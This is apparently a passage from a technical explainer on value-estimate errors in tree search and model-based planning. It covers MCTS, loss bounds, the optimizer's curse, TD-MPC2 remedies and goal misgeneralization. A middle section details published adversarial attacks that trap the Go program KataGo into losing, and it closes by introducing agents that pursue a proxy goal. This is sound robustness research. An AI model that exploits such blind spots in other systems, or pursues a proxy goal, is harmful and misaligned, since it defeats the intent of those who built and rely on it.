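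The policy output also limits which errors matter. Classical tree search gives every move the same prior probability, according to OpenSpiel's documentation, but AlphaZero's $P$ can be tiny. For an untried move with $P = 0.001$ and $c = 1.25$, $U$ reaches only about 0.035 over 800 simulations. If the leading move averages 0.1, the search never tries the other move, so it doesn't matter how much the network overrates the resulting position. Over five million simulations, $U$ would reach 2.8 if the move stayed untried, so the search certainly tries it. A longer search therefore reaches more of the network's errors as well as more real outcomes.

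### One wrong leaf and a wrong region

Suppose the network overrates one position by 1, which is half the distance between a loss and a win. If the search has visited the move leading to it 400 times, the error raises that move's average value by only 1/400, or 0.0025.

When search averages a neural network's estimates over a large subtree, their errors tend to cancel. Silver and colleagues think this is one reason why averaging suits neural networks, whose estimates can contain errors. Alpha-beta search, the traditional method in chess programs, instead assumes that each player picks the best-scoring continuation, so it carries the biggest errors up to the root. If 100 positions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, their average error has a standard deviation of 0.01, but the highest error is typically about 0.25.

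Errors cancel only if some are positive and others negative, and the search spreads its visits across them. Neither condition holds when the network overrates a whole region of similar positions. Suppose that after move B and a forced reply, the program has ten continuations, all truly worth 0. The network scores nine correctly, but the tenth leads to a region where it scores every position as +1. If the visits were spread evenly, B's average would be 0.1. With equal priors and $c = 1.25$, however, the search sends about 95% of 400 visits to the tenth continuation, which raises B's average to about 0.95.

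If the network were wrong only about the first position after the tenth continuation, the first visit would return 1 and later visits 0. The average for that continuation would fall to 1/2, then 1/3, and the search would soon switch to other continuations. When the network is wrong about a whole region, it makes the same error at each new position there, so the average does not fall.

There is a theorem about this for a related algorithm. Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, start from leaf estimates that are all within $\varepsilon_0$ of the truth. They prove that $n$ simulations bring the estimate at the root to within

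$$\delta\,\varepsilon_0 + O(n^{-1/2})$$

where $\delta$ is below 1 and depends on the depth of the tree. More simulations shrink the second term but not the first. To shrink the first, the tree has to get deeper. The theorem covers a version of tree search with a different exploration bonus from AlphaZero's, though Shah and colleagues point out that the two are similar in form. They also show that the older and often-cited convergence proof for standard MCTS is incomplete.

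### Planning over a fixed number of steps

A robot has no short list of legal moves, so its planner usually optimizes a whole sequence of actions. Like TD-MPC2, it looks for the plan with the highest total of predicted rewards $r_0, \dots, r_{H-1}$ and discounted final value:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{H-1} r_{H-1} + \gamma^H \hat V(s_H)$$

The robot executes only the first action of that plan before it plans again. LOOP, an earlier agent, plans with the same objective. Sikchi, Zhou and Held built and analysed it in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020).

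LOOP plans by repeatedly sampling action sequences from a bell-shaped distribution. In each round, it scores every sequence with the formula above, weights it by $\exp(\text{score}/\eta)$, where $\eta$ is a constant, and moves the distribution towards the weighted average. If the final value in a plan is too high by $e$, the plan's weight is too high by a factor of $\exp(\gamma^H e/\eta)$. With $\gamma^H e = 0.3$ and $\eta = 0.1$, that factor is about 20. The next round draws more sequences close to the overrated one, much as tree search sends more visits to an overrated branch.

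### The fork example with a frozen estimate

In the fork example, A is the better action, but the learned estimate for state 2, which B leads to, is 3 instead of 0. Suppose again that the agent collects its reward when it leaves state 1 or state 2, and the episode then ends. The system is now deployed and its estimates are frozen.

| Steps of lookahead | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
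| 1 | 0 + estimate of 1 = 1 | 0 + estimate of 3 = 3 | B |
| 2 | 0 + reward of 1 = 1 | 0 + reward of 0 = 0 | A |

The one-step planner picks B every time, however often it receives nothing, because it does not learn. The two-step planner picks A every time because its plans reach the real payoff and never use the estimate for state 2. The actor that stopped training after two updates picked A 35% of the time. Unlike that actor, the planner can improve without more training by looking further ahead.

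But if state 2 is the start of a corridor of $n$ states, all with an estimate of 3, the planner must look at least $n+1$ steps ahead to reach the payoff, and otherwise it picks B.

Tree search handles the basic fork easily. The first visit to B returns the estimate, 3. The second visit goes past state 2, reaches the end and returns 0. After $m$ visits, B's average is $3/m$, while A's is always 1. From the fourth visit on, B's average is lower, so the search turns to A.

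The corridor is harder, because the first $n$ visits to B all return 3. After $m$ visits, B's average is $3n/m$, which falls to 1 only after $3n$ visits. With 800 simulations, equal priors and no rescaling of the scores, B ends up with the most visits if the corridor has more than about 133 states. With 200 states and $c = 1.25$, B gets about 570 of the 800 visits. By then its average has dropped to 1.05, almost level with A's, but AlphaZero chooses by visit count, and B got most of its visits when its average was much higher.

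Whether an error matters can also depend on where the agent starts. Lin and colleagues ran a one-step planner on their six-state graph, which has a wrong value at one of its two end points. When the planner starts from the left, it goes to the better end and collects a reward of 10. It never visits the other end, so the error has no effect but is also never corrected. When the planner starts from the right, the same error leads it to the worse end.

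### How much can a value error cost?

For a planner with an exact model, there is a reassuring limit on the damage. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error of $\hat V$ against $V^*$ at any state. If the planner finds the best $H$-step plan and executes only the first action before planning again, its expected return falls short of the best possible by at most

$$\frac{2\gamma^H \varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

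The one-step case comes from Singh and Yee (1994), and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) sketches a proof. The planner compares actions by $r + \gamma \hat V(s')$, where $s'$ is the next state. At worst, this makes the best action look $\gamma\varepsilon$ too bad and some other action look $\gamma\varepsilon$ too good. The action it picks is therefore at most $2\gamma\varepsilon$ worse than the best one, assuming perfect play afterwards. But the planner can make a similar mistake at the next step, and the one after. If $L$ is the largest total loss from any state, then

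$$L \le 2\gamma\varepsilon + \gamma L, \qquad\text{so}\qquad L \le \frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

To extend this to $H$ steps, treat the later part of the plan as a better value function. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes multi-step lookahead in this way, as one-step lookahead on the solution of a problem that is one step shorter. Define an operator $T$ that improves a value function by looking one step ahead:

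$$(TV)(s) = \max_a \big[ r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\,V(s') \big]$$

If two value functions differ by at most $\varepsilon$, applying $T$ once leaves them differing by at most $\gamma\varepsilon$. Applying $T$ to $V^*$ changes nothing, because $V^*$ already assumes the best choice at every step. So $T\hat V$ is within $\gamma\varepsilon$ of $V^*$, and $T^{H-1}\hat V$ is within $\gamma^{H-1}\varepsilon$. *Beyond the One-Step Greedy Approach in Reinforcement Learning* (Efroni, Dalal and colleagues, 2018) points out that the first action of the best $H$-step plan is exactly what a one-step planner would choose using $T^{H-1}\hat V$. Replacing $\varepsilon$ with $\gamma^{H-1}\varepsilon$ in the one-step bound gives the result.

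With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound shrinks quickly. (If every reward is between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 10.)

| Steps of lookahead, $H$ | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 |
| 5 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 0.24 |

Lookahead reduces the bound much less when discounting is weaker. MuZero uses $\gamma = 0.997$ for Atari games. With the same $\varepsilon$, the bound is 66 with one step of lookahead and 65 with ten, and halving it takes about 231 steps.

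Board games usually have no discounting, so the bound is infinite and therefore uninformative. For a task of exactly $N$ steps without discounting, *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) shows that one-step lookahead can lose up to $2N\varepsilon$. With an error of 0.1 and 40 moves, this limit is 8, but a win and a loss differ by only 2. Worst-case bounds can't explain why AlphaZero plays well. Its errors probably aren't arranged in the worst possible way, and its search often reaches the end of the game, where the result is known.

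### The bound in TD-M(PC)²

Lin and colleagues print a different bound, which they adapted from Sikchi and colleagues. It limits the planner's loss in the long run, after many rounds of training:

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma^H}\left[\, C(\epsilon_m, H, \gamma) + \frac{\epsilon_p}{2} + \frac{\gamma^H(1+\gamma^2)}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\epsilon_k \right]$$

This bound allows for a learned model that is wrong by up to $\epsilon_m$ and a planner whose plans fall short of the best plan by up to $\epsilon_p$. The model term $C$ grows with the length of the plan because model errors accumulate at each step. With rewards up to 1, values up to 10, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon_m = 0.01$, $C$ rises from 0.09 at one step to 0.59 at ten. Looking further ahead therefore reduces the effect of value errors but increases model error. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that this may be why longer search improved MuZero's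 play much less in Atari games than in Go.

The value error $\epsilon_k$ also has a different meaning here. It is the largest error against $V^{\pi_k}$, the value of the auxiliary policy after $k$ rounds of training, and not against $V^*$. That policy may itself be far from optimal. If training works by approximate policy iteration (estimate the current policy's value, improve the policy against the estimate, repeat), the policy's long-run shortfall is at most $2\gamma\epsilon_k/(1-\gamma)^2$. Adding $\epsilon_k$ itself gives a limit on the error against $V^*$:

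$$\left(\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2} + 1\right)\epsilon_k = \frac{1+\gamma^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\epsilon_k$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$ the factor is 181. Even with an exact model and a perfect planner, the bound at $H = 10$ is about 19 when $\epsilon_k$ is 0.1, compared with 0.70 for an error of 0.1 measured against $V^*$.

The denominators differ as well, and $1-\gamma^H$ appears to be wrong for an agent that replans at every step. The proof advances $H$ steps at a time, as if the agent carried out each plan in full. Sikchi and colleagues measure the error against $V^*$, so with an exact model and planner their bound reduces to $2\gamma^H\varepsilon/(1-\gamma^H)$, which a small counterexample violates.

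Suppose an agent can wait, for a reward of 0, or go. Going earns 0.16, and so does every step afterwards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the best course is to go at once, which is worth 1.6. The state after going is also worth 1.6, and so is the state after that, where the agent then stays. The learned estimates are 1.6 for the start, 1.7 for the next state and 1.5 for the last, so $\varepsilon = 0.1$. A two-step planner compares

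- going now: $0.16 + 0.9 \times 0.16 + 0.81 \times 1.5 = 1.519$
- waiting, then going: $0 + 0.9 \times 0.16 + 0.81 \times 1.7 = 1.521$

The agent waits, faces the same comparison at the next step, and waits again, so it never goes. It loses the full 1.6, which is just within the limit of 1.62 from $2\gamma^H\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ but well above the 0.85 from the version with $1-\gamma^H$ as the denominator. If it carried out both steps of its plan before replanning, it would go on the second step and lose only 0.16. Efroni and colleagues warn in a similar context that $\gamma^H$ can't simply replace $\gamma$ everywhere in older results.

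### Choosing the best of many noisy scores

A planner that compares more moves has more chances to pick one because of an error. Suppose one move is worth 0.2 and the network scores it exactly. All the other moves are worth 0, and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. Each worthless move has about a 2.3% chance of outscoring the good one, because its error must be more than two standard deviations above the mean. With $n$ worthless moves, the probability that at least one outscores the good move is $1 - 0.97725^n$.

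| Worthless moves | Probability that one outscores the good move | Average of their highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0 |
| 10 | 21% | 0.15 |
| 100 | 90% | 0.25 |

The network is equally accurate in all three rows, and its estimates are unbiased. But picking the move with the highest score favours moves with positive errors, an effect called the optimizer's curse. The same effect leads DDPG's actor to actions whose values the critic overestimates, but in search it happens anew at each decision.

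The optimizer's curse is consistent with the bound because $\varepsilon$ is the *largest* error, not the typical one. The planner can choose a worthless move only if that move's error is above 0.2, so whenever it chooses wrongly here, $\varepsilon$ is also above 0.2 and the loss of 0.2 stays within the bound. The bound limits the size of a loss but not its probability, which the calculation gives. A planner can therefore stay within the bound at every decision and still choose the wrong move 90% of the time.

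The two also respond differently to longer plans. With ten actions per step, there are $10^H$ possible plans of $H$ steps. The highest of $n$ independent errors with standard deviation $\sigma$ averages at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$. If all plans are equally good and the planner checks every one, it overrates the plan it picks by roughly

$$\gamma^H \sigma \sqrt{2H \ln 10}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the overrating is 0.19 at one step, 0.28 at five, 0.24 at ten and 0.12 at twenty. It rises at first because the growing number of plans adds more to it than discounting removes. The bound falls from the start because it already uses the worst-case error at every depth. Real planners try far fewer plans than this, and many plans end in similar states, so the effect is probably smaller in practice.

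Two features of LOOP should limit how much value-network errors affect the chosen move. First, the planner draws many of its candidate plans from around the trained actor's choices. Sikchi and colleagues introduced this to stop the planner's data from drifting too far from the actor's behaviour, but it also excludes many strange plans that might score well by mistake. Second, when LOOP learns from a fixed dataset, it scores each plan with several learned models and subtracts a penalty if their scores disagree, though this can't correct for errors that all the models share.

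### When errors are correlated

A network's errors on similar positions are probably correlated, and the effect on the choice of move depends on which positions share the error. If the network overrates every move by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change. If the worthless moves share part of their error with each other but not with the good move, there are fewer independent chances for one of them to be rated above it. With 100 worthless moves, a correlation of 0.5 between their errors reduces the probability of a wrong choice from 90% to about 38%. If their errors are identical, the probability is 2.3%, the same as with a single worthless move.

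Correlation between errors *within* the subtree below a move has the opposite effect, because it keeps averaging from cancelling them. Suppose the search scores each of the 100 worthless moves by taking a plain average over 100 positions below it, and errors are independent between moves.

| Errors of the positions below one move | Standard deviation of the move's average | Probability of a wrong choice |
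|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.01 | Practically 0 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 0.07 | 22% |
| Identical | 0.10 | 90% |

Averaging the value network's estimates over many positions almost eliminates the optimizer's curse if their errors are independent, but doesn't reduce it if the errors are identical. When all the positions in a region share the same error, extra simulations there don't help until some of them reach a real reward, a finished game or a position that the network evaluates correctly.

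## Do more search and more training remove value errors?

Search can expose a value error by reaching the real outcome, and training can correct it if the agent visits the position and learns from the result. Neither is guaranteed to work. In some artificial games, more search leads to worse moves. In Go, attackers have found positions that a superhuman program misplays even after a billion simulations. In robot control, a planner can steer the agent away from the states that would expose an error, which keeps those states out of the training data.

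### Games in which deeper search plays worse

In the 1980s, researchers found artificial games in which a program chose worse moves the deeper it searched, an effect called lookahead pathology (recounted in Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022, *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*). In these games, each line of play ended in a win or a loss that was independent of the results of neighbouring lines. The programs used minimax search, which assumes that each player picks the best-scoring continuation.

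Searching deeper can make a program's judgments less accurate, as a small calculation shows. Suppose every position has two moves, the proportion of wins to losses is the same at every depth, and the program misjudges 1% of the positions where its search stops.

- A position is lost if both moves lead to positions that the opponent wins. Misjudging either one makes the lost position look won, so the error rate roughly doubles.
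- A position is won if at least one move leads to a position that the opponent loses. In this game, 76% of won positions have only one such move, and misjudging it makes the won position look lost.

The error rate therefore grows by a factor of about 2 × 0.76, or 1.5, over two levels. A search ten levels deep misjudges about 7.7% of won positions, compared with 1% without search.

Most real games don't behave like this. According to Nguyen and Ramanujan, Dana Nau and colleagues concluded in 2010 that the pathology is strongest when each position has many moves, nearby positions have dissimilar values, and the evaluation has few distinct scores. The calculation helps explain the first two conditions. With more moves, a lost position has more successors that the program could misjudge. If nearby positions have similar values, a won position usually has several winning moves, and the program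 would have to misjudge all of them to misjudge the position. Nau and colleagues did find the pathology in parts of chess and in some variants of the board game Kalah.

Monte Carlo tree search averages scores instead of taking the best one, so it might have avoided the problem. To test this, Nguyen and Ramanujan invented a family of games in which a player in a won position always has at least one move that keeps the win. Each of the other moves gives up the win with a fixed probability, called the *critical rate*. At a rate of 0 every move keeps the win, and at a rate of 1 only one move does.

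They generated 500 games for each combination of settings and ran UCT, the most common form of MCTS, with between 10 and 100,000 simulations. At a critical rate of 1, more search made UCT's choices worse regardless of the number of moves, the evaluation method or the amount of exploration. At 0.9, this happened mainly in games with many moves and when UCT spread its visits evenly. At 0.5, the effect almost disappeared. The evaluation had many distinct scores, so more search can make choices worse even when the evaluation isn't coarse.

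They also proved that UCT can get worse with more search even if it knows the true value of every position. With two moves per position and a critical rate of 1, the share of won positions below each of the first player's moves changes as follows:

| Moves played | Below the winning move | Below the losing move | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| 2 | 100% | 50% | 50 points |
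| 3 | 50% | 25% | 25 points |
| 4 | 75% | 62.5% | 12.5 points |

After ten moves, the gap is 0.2 points. If UCT explores evenly, most of the positions it averages are in the deepest levels, where the two moves look almost the same. The positions UCT happens to visit then largely determine which move gets the higher average.

The theorem assumes an exploration constant of at least $\sqrt{N^3/(2\ln N)}$ for $N$ simulations. For 800 simulations that is about 6,200, far larger than the scores, which lie between −1 and +1. The same effect appeared in the experiments at much lower constants, but AlphaZero concentrates its visits on a few moves, so this kind of dilution affects it less.

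It isn't clear how much of this applies to real games. Nguyen and Ramanujan used the chess engine Stockfish to estimate critical rates and found rates above 0.9 in about 40–50% of the positions they sampled. But the rate in chess changes during a game, whereas their artificial games keep it constant, and they did not show that MCTS plays chess worse with more search.

### An attack on a superhuman Go program

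KataGo is a strong open-source Go program trained in much the same way as AlphaZero. It has one neural network with policy and value outputs, and it chooses moves by MCTS. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program, the adversary, to beat a frozen copy of KataGo.

The adversary trained on games against KataGo instead of games against itself, and it learned only from its own moves. Its tree search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Wang and colleagues let it run that network on any position but gave it no access to the weights. It first played early KataGo networks without search, then stronger networks, and finally KataGo with more search.

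A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first adversary got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules used in its training. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. After KataGo's last move, its value output estimated its chance of winning at over 99.5%, but it won 1.2% of those games.

A little search eliminated this error. The adversary's win rate fell to 15% when KataGo ran 8 simulations per move, and the adversary could no longer exploit KataGo at 32. The search only had to look two moves ahead to find the real outcome, because if KataGo passes and the opponent passes in reply, the game ends and the rules determine the score.

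Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing too early and trained another adversary, which found an error that is much harder to fix with more search. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. The adversary lures KataGo into building a closed loop of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo could usually save the group with a simple move but doesn't play it in time.

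| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 simulations per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million simulations take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary's 72% win rate against KataGo at that setting comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Training the adversary took 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The adversary plays Go badly enough that even amateurs can beat it.

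KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of a game that it goes on to lose. The estimate often collapses only one move before the adversary captures its group. *Game analysis*, a page of annotated games that accompanies the research, describes a game in which the estimate swung repeatedly: 91% at move 248, below 1% at move 250, above 99% at move 254, below 1% at move 266, 99% at move 268 and below 1% at move 272. The adversary captured the group on the next move. KataGo was running 4,096 simulations per move.

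To see how much search KataGo would have needed, a Go expert on the team took ten games it had lost with 1,600 simulations per move. In each, he found the last position where it could still have won. KataGo then searched these positions again with more simulations.

| Simulations | Positions in which KataGo chose a winning move |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
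| 100,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

Search helps here, but these games came from an adversary that had trained against KataGo using at most 256 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost to the final adversary while using a million simulations per move. Even with a billion simulations, KataGo chose a losing move in all five.

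The final adversary seems to have learned to set traps that take more moves to complete. KataGo's last chance to prevent the capture came an average of 6.4 moves before it in the games against the weaker search, and 8.4 moves before it in the games that the final adversary won against ten million simulations. This fits the earlier example of a network that overrates a whole region of similar positions. If KataGo misjudges every position in which the loop is still on the board, extra simulations keep returning the same wrong score until some of them reach the capture.

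### What the attack says about the value network

KataGo's policy output must also be wrong in these positions, because without search KataGo chooses its moves from that output, and it lost all 1,000 games it played that way. If the policy output gives the saving move a very low probability, the search may hardly try it, so these results don't show that the value network alone causes the losses. To separate the two causes, one could combine KataGo's policy output with an accurate value estimate, or its value output with an accurate policy, and see which combination still loses.

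The two errors may have the same cause. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on pairs of positions that differed by one stone, which completed or broke the loop. The activity was similar up to layer 25, but a few channels in layer 26 differed strongly. KataGo may have learned one faulty way of judging loops that affects both outputs.

The win rates also don't measure how often KataGo goes wrong against ordinary opponents, because loops like these are normally very rare and the adversary wins by producing them in game after game. A Go expert on the team learned to do the same by studying the adversary's games, and won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server without help from a computer. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Those rates are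 low, but even the best human players almost never beat either program.

### Training KataGo on its mistakes

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such loops, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. This worked against the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network running only 32 simulations per move. But the adversary began to win again after Wang and colleagues continued training it against the new network.

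Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked KataGo's later networks in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The table's 27% win rate against the December 2023 network comes from *Positional adversarial training*, a companion page with annotated games.

| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Loop, after further training | 4,096 | 47% |
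| May 2023 | The same | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023 | New version of the loop | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | The same | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | Larger loop | 65,536 | 56% |

The gift attack is the only one in the table that doesn't use a loop. KataGo plays two stones that the adversary can capture, expecting to capture one back. But a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, so a group of the adversary's stones that should have died survives. KataGo trained with this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the moves the rule forbids. The attack works much less well when KataGo searches more, although 512 simulations are well above the 64 that Tseng and colleagues consider enough for superhuman play.

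They also tried a more thorough defence, which ran for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary, and the adversary then learned to beat the improved KataGo. Games against the adversary made up 18% of KataGo's training games in each round. The final KataGo rarely lost to any of the adversaries it had trained against. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train this KataGo, won 81% of games at 512 simulations per move. The new adversary also used a loop, but a long one.

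At 4,096 simulations per move, however, the same adversary won only 4% of games. The original adversary had won 97.3% at that setting against the undefended KataGo, so training and search together made the program harder to beat. The ninth adversary in the series, which had trained for longer, still won 42% of games against the final KataGo at 65,536 simulations per move.

A program that has seen thousands of loops still misjudges new kinds. KataGo's developer suggested that this happens because its convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods, learns a local rule for whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program with a vision transformer, an architecture that can relate distant parts of the board directly. An adversary still used a loop to beat it in 78% of games at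 65,536 simulations per move, so the convolutional design can't be the whole cause.

They think self-play is a more likely cause. If both sides misjudge loops in the same way, neither is likely to build or attack one, so the error rarely makes either side lose a game. The value network may then get too few examples to correct the error. They didn't test this explanation directly, but it fits how little training KataGo needed to handle loops once its training games included them.

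In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their win rates don't measure how well KataGo networks from 2025 and 2026 would resist a new attack.

### How planning hides errors from training

Suppose the planner in the fork example keeps learning, with the same learning rate of 0.5. A one-step planner goes to state 2, receives no reward, and lowers its estimate of 3. After two such visits, it picks the better action.

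A two-step planner with an accurate model finds that state 2 gives no reward, so it picks the better action from the start. It therefore never visits state 2, and if training uses only visited states, the value estimate for state 2 stays at 3. The error is harmless until the planner has to rely on that estimate. If engineers later shorten the lookahead to one step to reduce computing time, the planner will use the estimate and the agent will go to state 2.

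In the six-state graph from *TD-M(PC)²*, a planner that starts on the left avoids the overrated end in the same way. Lin and colleagues point out that a greedy policy with no lookahead would go straight to that end and correct the estimate there. Planning delays this correction because it keeps the agent away from that end.

TD-MPC2 has a further problem, because its planner collects the data while its value network learns the value of a separate policy. The training target for the value network is

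$$r + \gamma\, \hat{Q}(s', a'), \qquad a' \sim \pi(s')$$

The reward $r$ and next state $s'$ come from the planner's action, but the next action $a'$ comes from the policy, which is trained to choose actions with high $\hat{Q}$ values. If the policy settles on an action that $\hat{Q}$ overestimates and the planner never takes, the agent never observes a reward that could correct the estimate, and the error spreads to earlier states through the target. Offline training has the same problem, but here it occurs even though the agent is still collecting new data.

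Lin and colleagues' measurements of TD-MPC2's overestimation cover four tasks.

| Task | Action dimensions | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper-Stand | 4 | 15% |
| Dog-Trot | 36 | 231% |
| h1hand-slide (humanoid) | 61 | 746% |
| h1hand-run (humanoid) | 61 | 2,159% |

These percentages are relative to the value of the learned policy, not the planner. Suppose the policy would earn 10 from some state, the planner would earn 100, and the estimate is 100. The overestimate is then 900%, even though the estimate is correct for the planner. The table therefore doesn't show how much the errors distort the planner's choices, though TD-MPC2 performed poorly on many of the humanoid tasks.

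Lin and colleagues also argue mathematically that the mismatch gets worse over time. Let $\delta_k$ be the largest gap between the planner's value and the policy's value after $k$ rounds of training, and $\epsilon_k$ the largest value error. With an exact model and a perfect planner, their bound takes the form

$$\delta_k \le A\,\delta_{k-1} + B\,\epsilon_{k-1}, \qquad A = \frac{1+\gamma^H}{1-\gamma^H}, \qquad B = \frac{2(\gamma+\gamma^H)}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma^H)}$$

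With $\gamma = 0.9$ and TD-MPC2's three-step plans, $A$ is 6.4, so the bound grows more than sixfold in each round and soon exceeds the largest possible gap. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose but still conclude from it that the gap will always be relatively large. An upper bound can't show that, because it allows errors to accumulate but doesn't prove that they do.

Experiments give better evidence of a gap between the policy and the planner. In *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran TD-MPC2's learned policy on its own and compared it with the planner. The two performed about equally well on Walker Run, a fairly simple task, but on Humanoid Run and Dog Run the planner did well while the policy struggled to improve. On those two tasks, the value network was therefore learning what a weak policy would achieve, and the planner used those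 values to estimate what would follow its own plans.

### Bringing the policy closer to the planner

Lin and colleagues' remedy is to train the policy to stay near the actions that the planner has taken. The policy now maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[\hat{Q}(s,a) - \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + \beta \log \mu(a \mid s)\big]$$

The first term favours actions with a high estimated value, and the second keeps the policy somewhat random. The third term, which is new, heavily penalises actions that the planner would almost never take. In this term, $\mu(a \mid s)$ is the probability of the action under the planner's recorded behaviour. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the second and third terms.

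In the fork example, a policy with this penalty would follow the two-step planner to state 1. The estimate for state 2 would still be 3, but it would no longer enter the training targets for earlier states. The penalty can thus make an error harmless without correcting it. It also affects planning at deployment, because TD-MPC2 estimates the value of each plan's final state using the action the policy would take there.

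The change takes fewer than ten lines of code. It greatly reduced the overestimate on all four tasks in the table and more than doubled TD-MPC2's average performance on a set of humanoid tasks. On seven other high-dimensional tasks, the average gain was small, and most of it came from the simulated dogs. In a test on two tasks, a policy that only imitated the planner, without maximizing $\hat{Q}$, did nearly as well. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from avoiding unfamiliar actions.

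Wang, Guo and colleagues propose Bootstrapped MPC, in which the policy learns from the start to copy the planner's distribution over actions, and the value network learns the value of that policy. The planner's old decisions go out of date as the networks improve, so the method needs to plan again for stored states. Because replanning every training example would be too slow, the method replans 20 of the 256 examples in the batch after every tenth update, or about 0.8% of examples across all batches, and stores the results.

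On seven difficult movement tasks, Bootstrapped MPC took an average of 90,000 environment steps to reach a good score, compared with 360,000 for TD-MPC2. A better policy could help by suggesting better plans or by giving the value network a better policy to evaluate. Wang, Guo and colleagues separated these effects on Dog Run and Humanoid Run.

| Use of the imitating policy | Did performance improve? |
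|---|---|
| Suggests plans, while the value network still evaluates the old policy | No |
| Suggests plans together with the old policy, with value learning unchanged | No |
| Replaces the old policy, so the value network evaluates it | Yes |

This is good evidence that the benefit comes through the value network. They inferred better value estimates from the improved performance and the smaller gap between policy and planner, whereas Lin and colleagues measured the value error directly. The two studies support each other because both changed which policy the value network evaluates and got better results on hard tasks.

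The imitating policy also performs nearly as well as the planner on the tasks where Wang, Guo and colleagues compared them. They suggest running the policy alone when a robot has to react quickly. The deployed system would then no longer use its value network, although planning with that network would have shaped everything the policy learned.

### Penalizing uncertain values

*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) changes how the planner uses the value estimate. Its planner starts with five action sequences from the learned policy and improves each by following the gradient of its predicted score. This takes 15 evaluations of the world model per decision, compared with 9,216 for TD-MPC2's usual planner. But following the gradient of a learned value can lead the planner towards errors in that value, as it does for DDPG's actor.

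To discourage this, Dream-MPC subtracts a penalty at every step of the plan when several value networks disagree. The penalty is $0.01\,m\sigma$, where $m$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the networks' estimates. The planner can use this penalty with networks that have already finished training, and the penalty does not change their estimates. Across 24 control tasks, Dream-MPC often improved on the policy it started from, and it performed best when it started from Bootstrapped MPC's policy.

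The penalty depends heavily on the scale of the rewards. Suppose five value networks estimate the value of state 2 in the fork example as 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation is about 1.4, so the penalty on the final value is about 0.04 and the score is 2.96. A one-step planner still chooses state 2 over state 1, which all five networks estimate at 1. If every reward and estimate were 100 times larger, the penalty would be 10,000 times larger, or about 424. State 2 would then score −124, far below its true value of 0, and the planner would choose state 1. If the mean estimate were negative, more disagreement between the networks would raise the score.

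Disagreement among the networks also reveals an error only if their errors differ. If all five networks rated state 2 at 3, the penalty would be zero and the one-step planner would go there at any reward scale.

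## Do a policy and its value estimate learn the same goal?

In situations unlike its training, a value estimate may rate states as if reward came from something other than its real source. A policy can also act as if reward came from the wrong source, but not necessarily the same wrong source, even if the two were trained together on the same rewards. When they differ, the value estimate is a poor guide to what the policy will do.

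### Goal misgeneralization

An agent that does badly in a new environment may have lost its skills there, so that it gets stuck or runs into hazards, or it may have kept its skills but use them to pursue the wrong goal. Researchers call the second failure *goal misgeneralization*. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first demonstrations of it in deep reinforcement learning. It can happen even when the reward is exactly what the designers intended, if some other feature, called a *proxy*, is correlated with the reward throughout training but not later.

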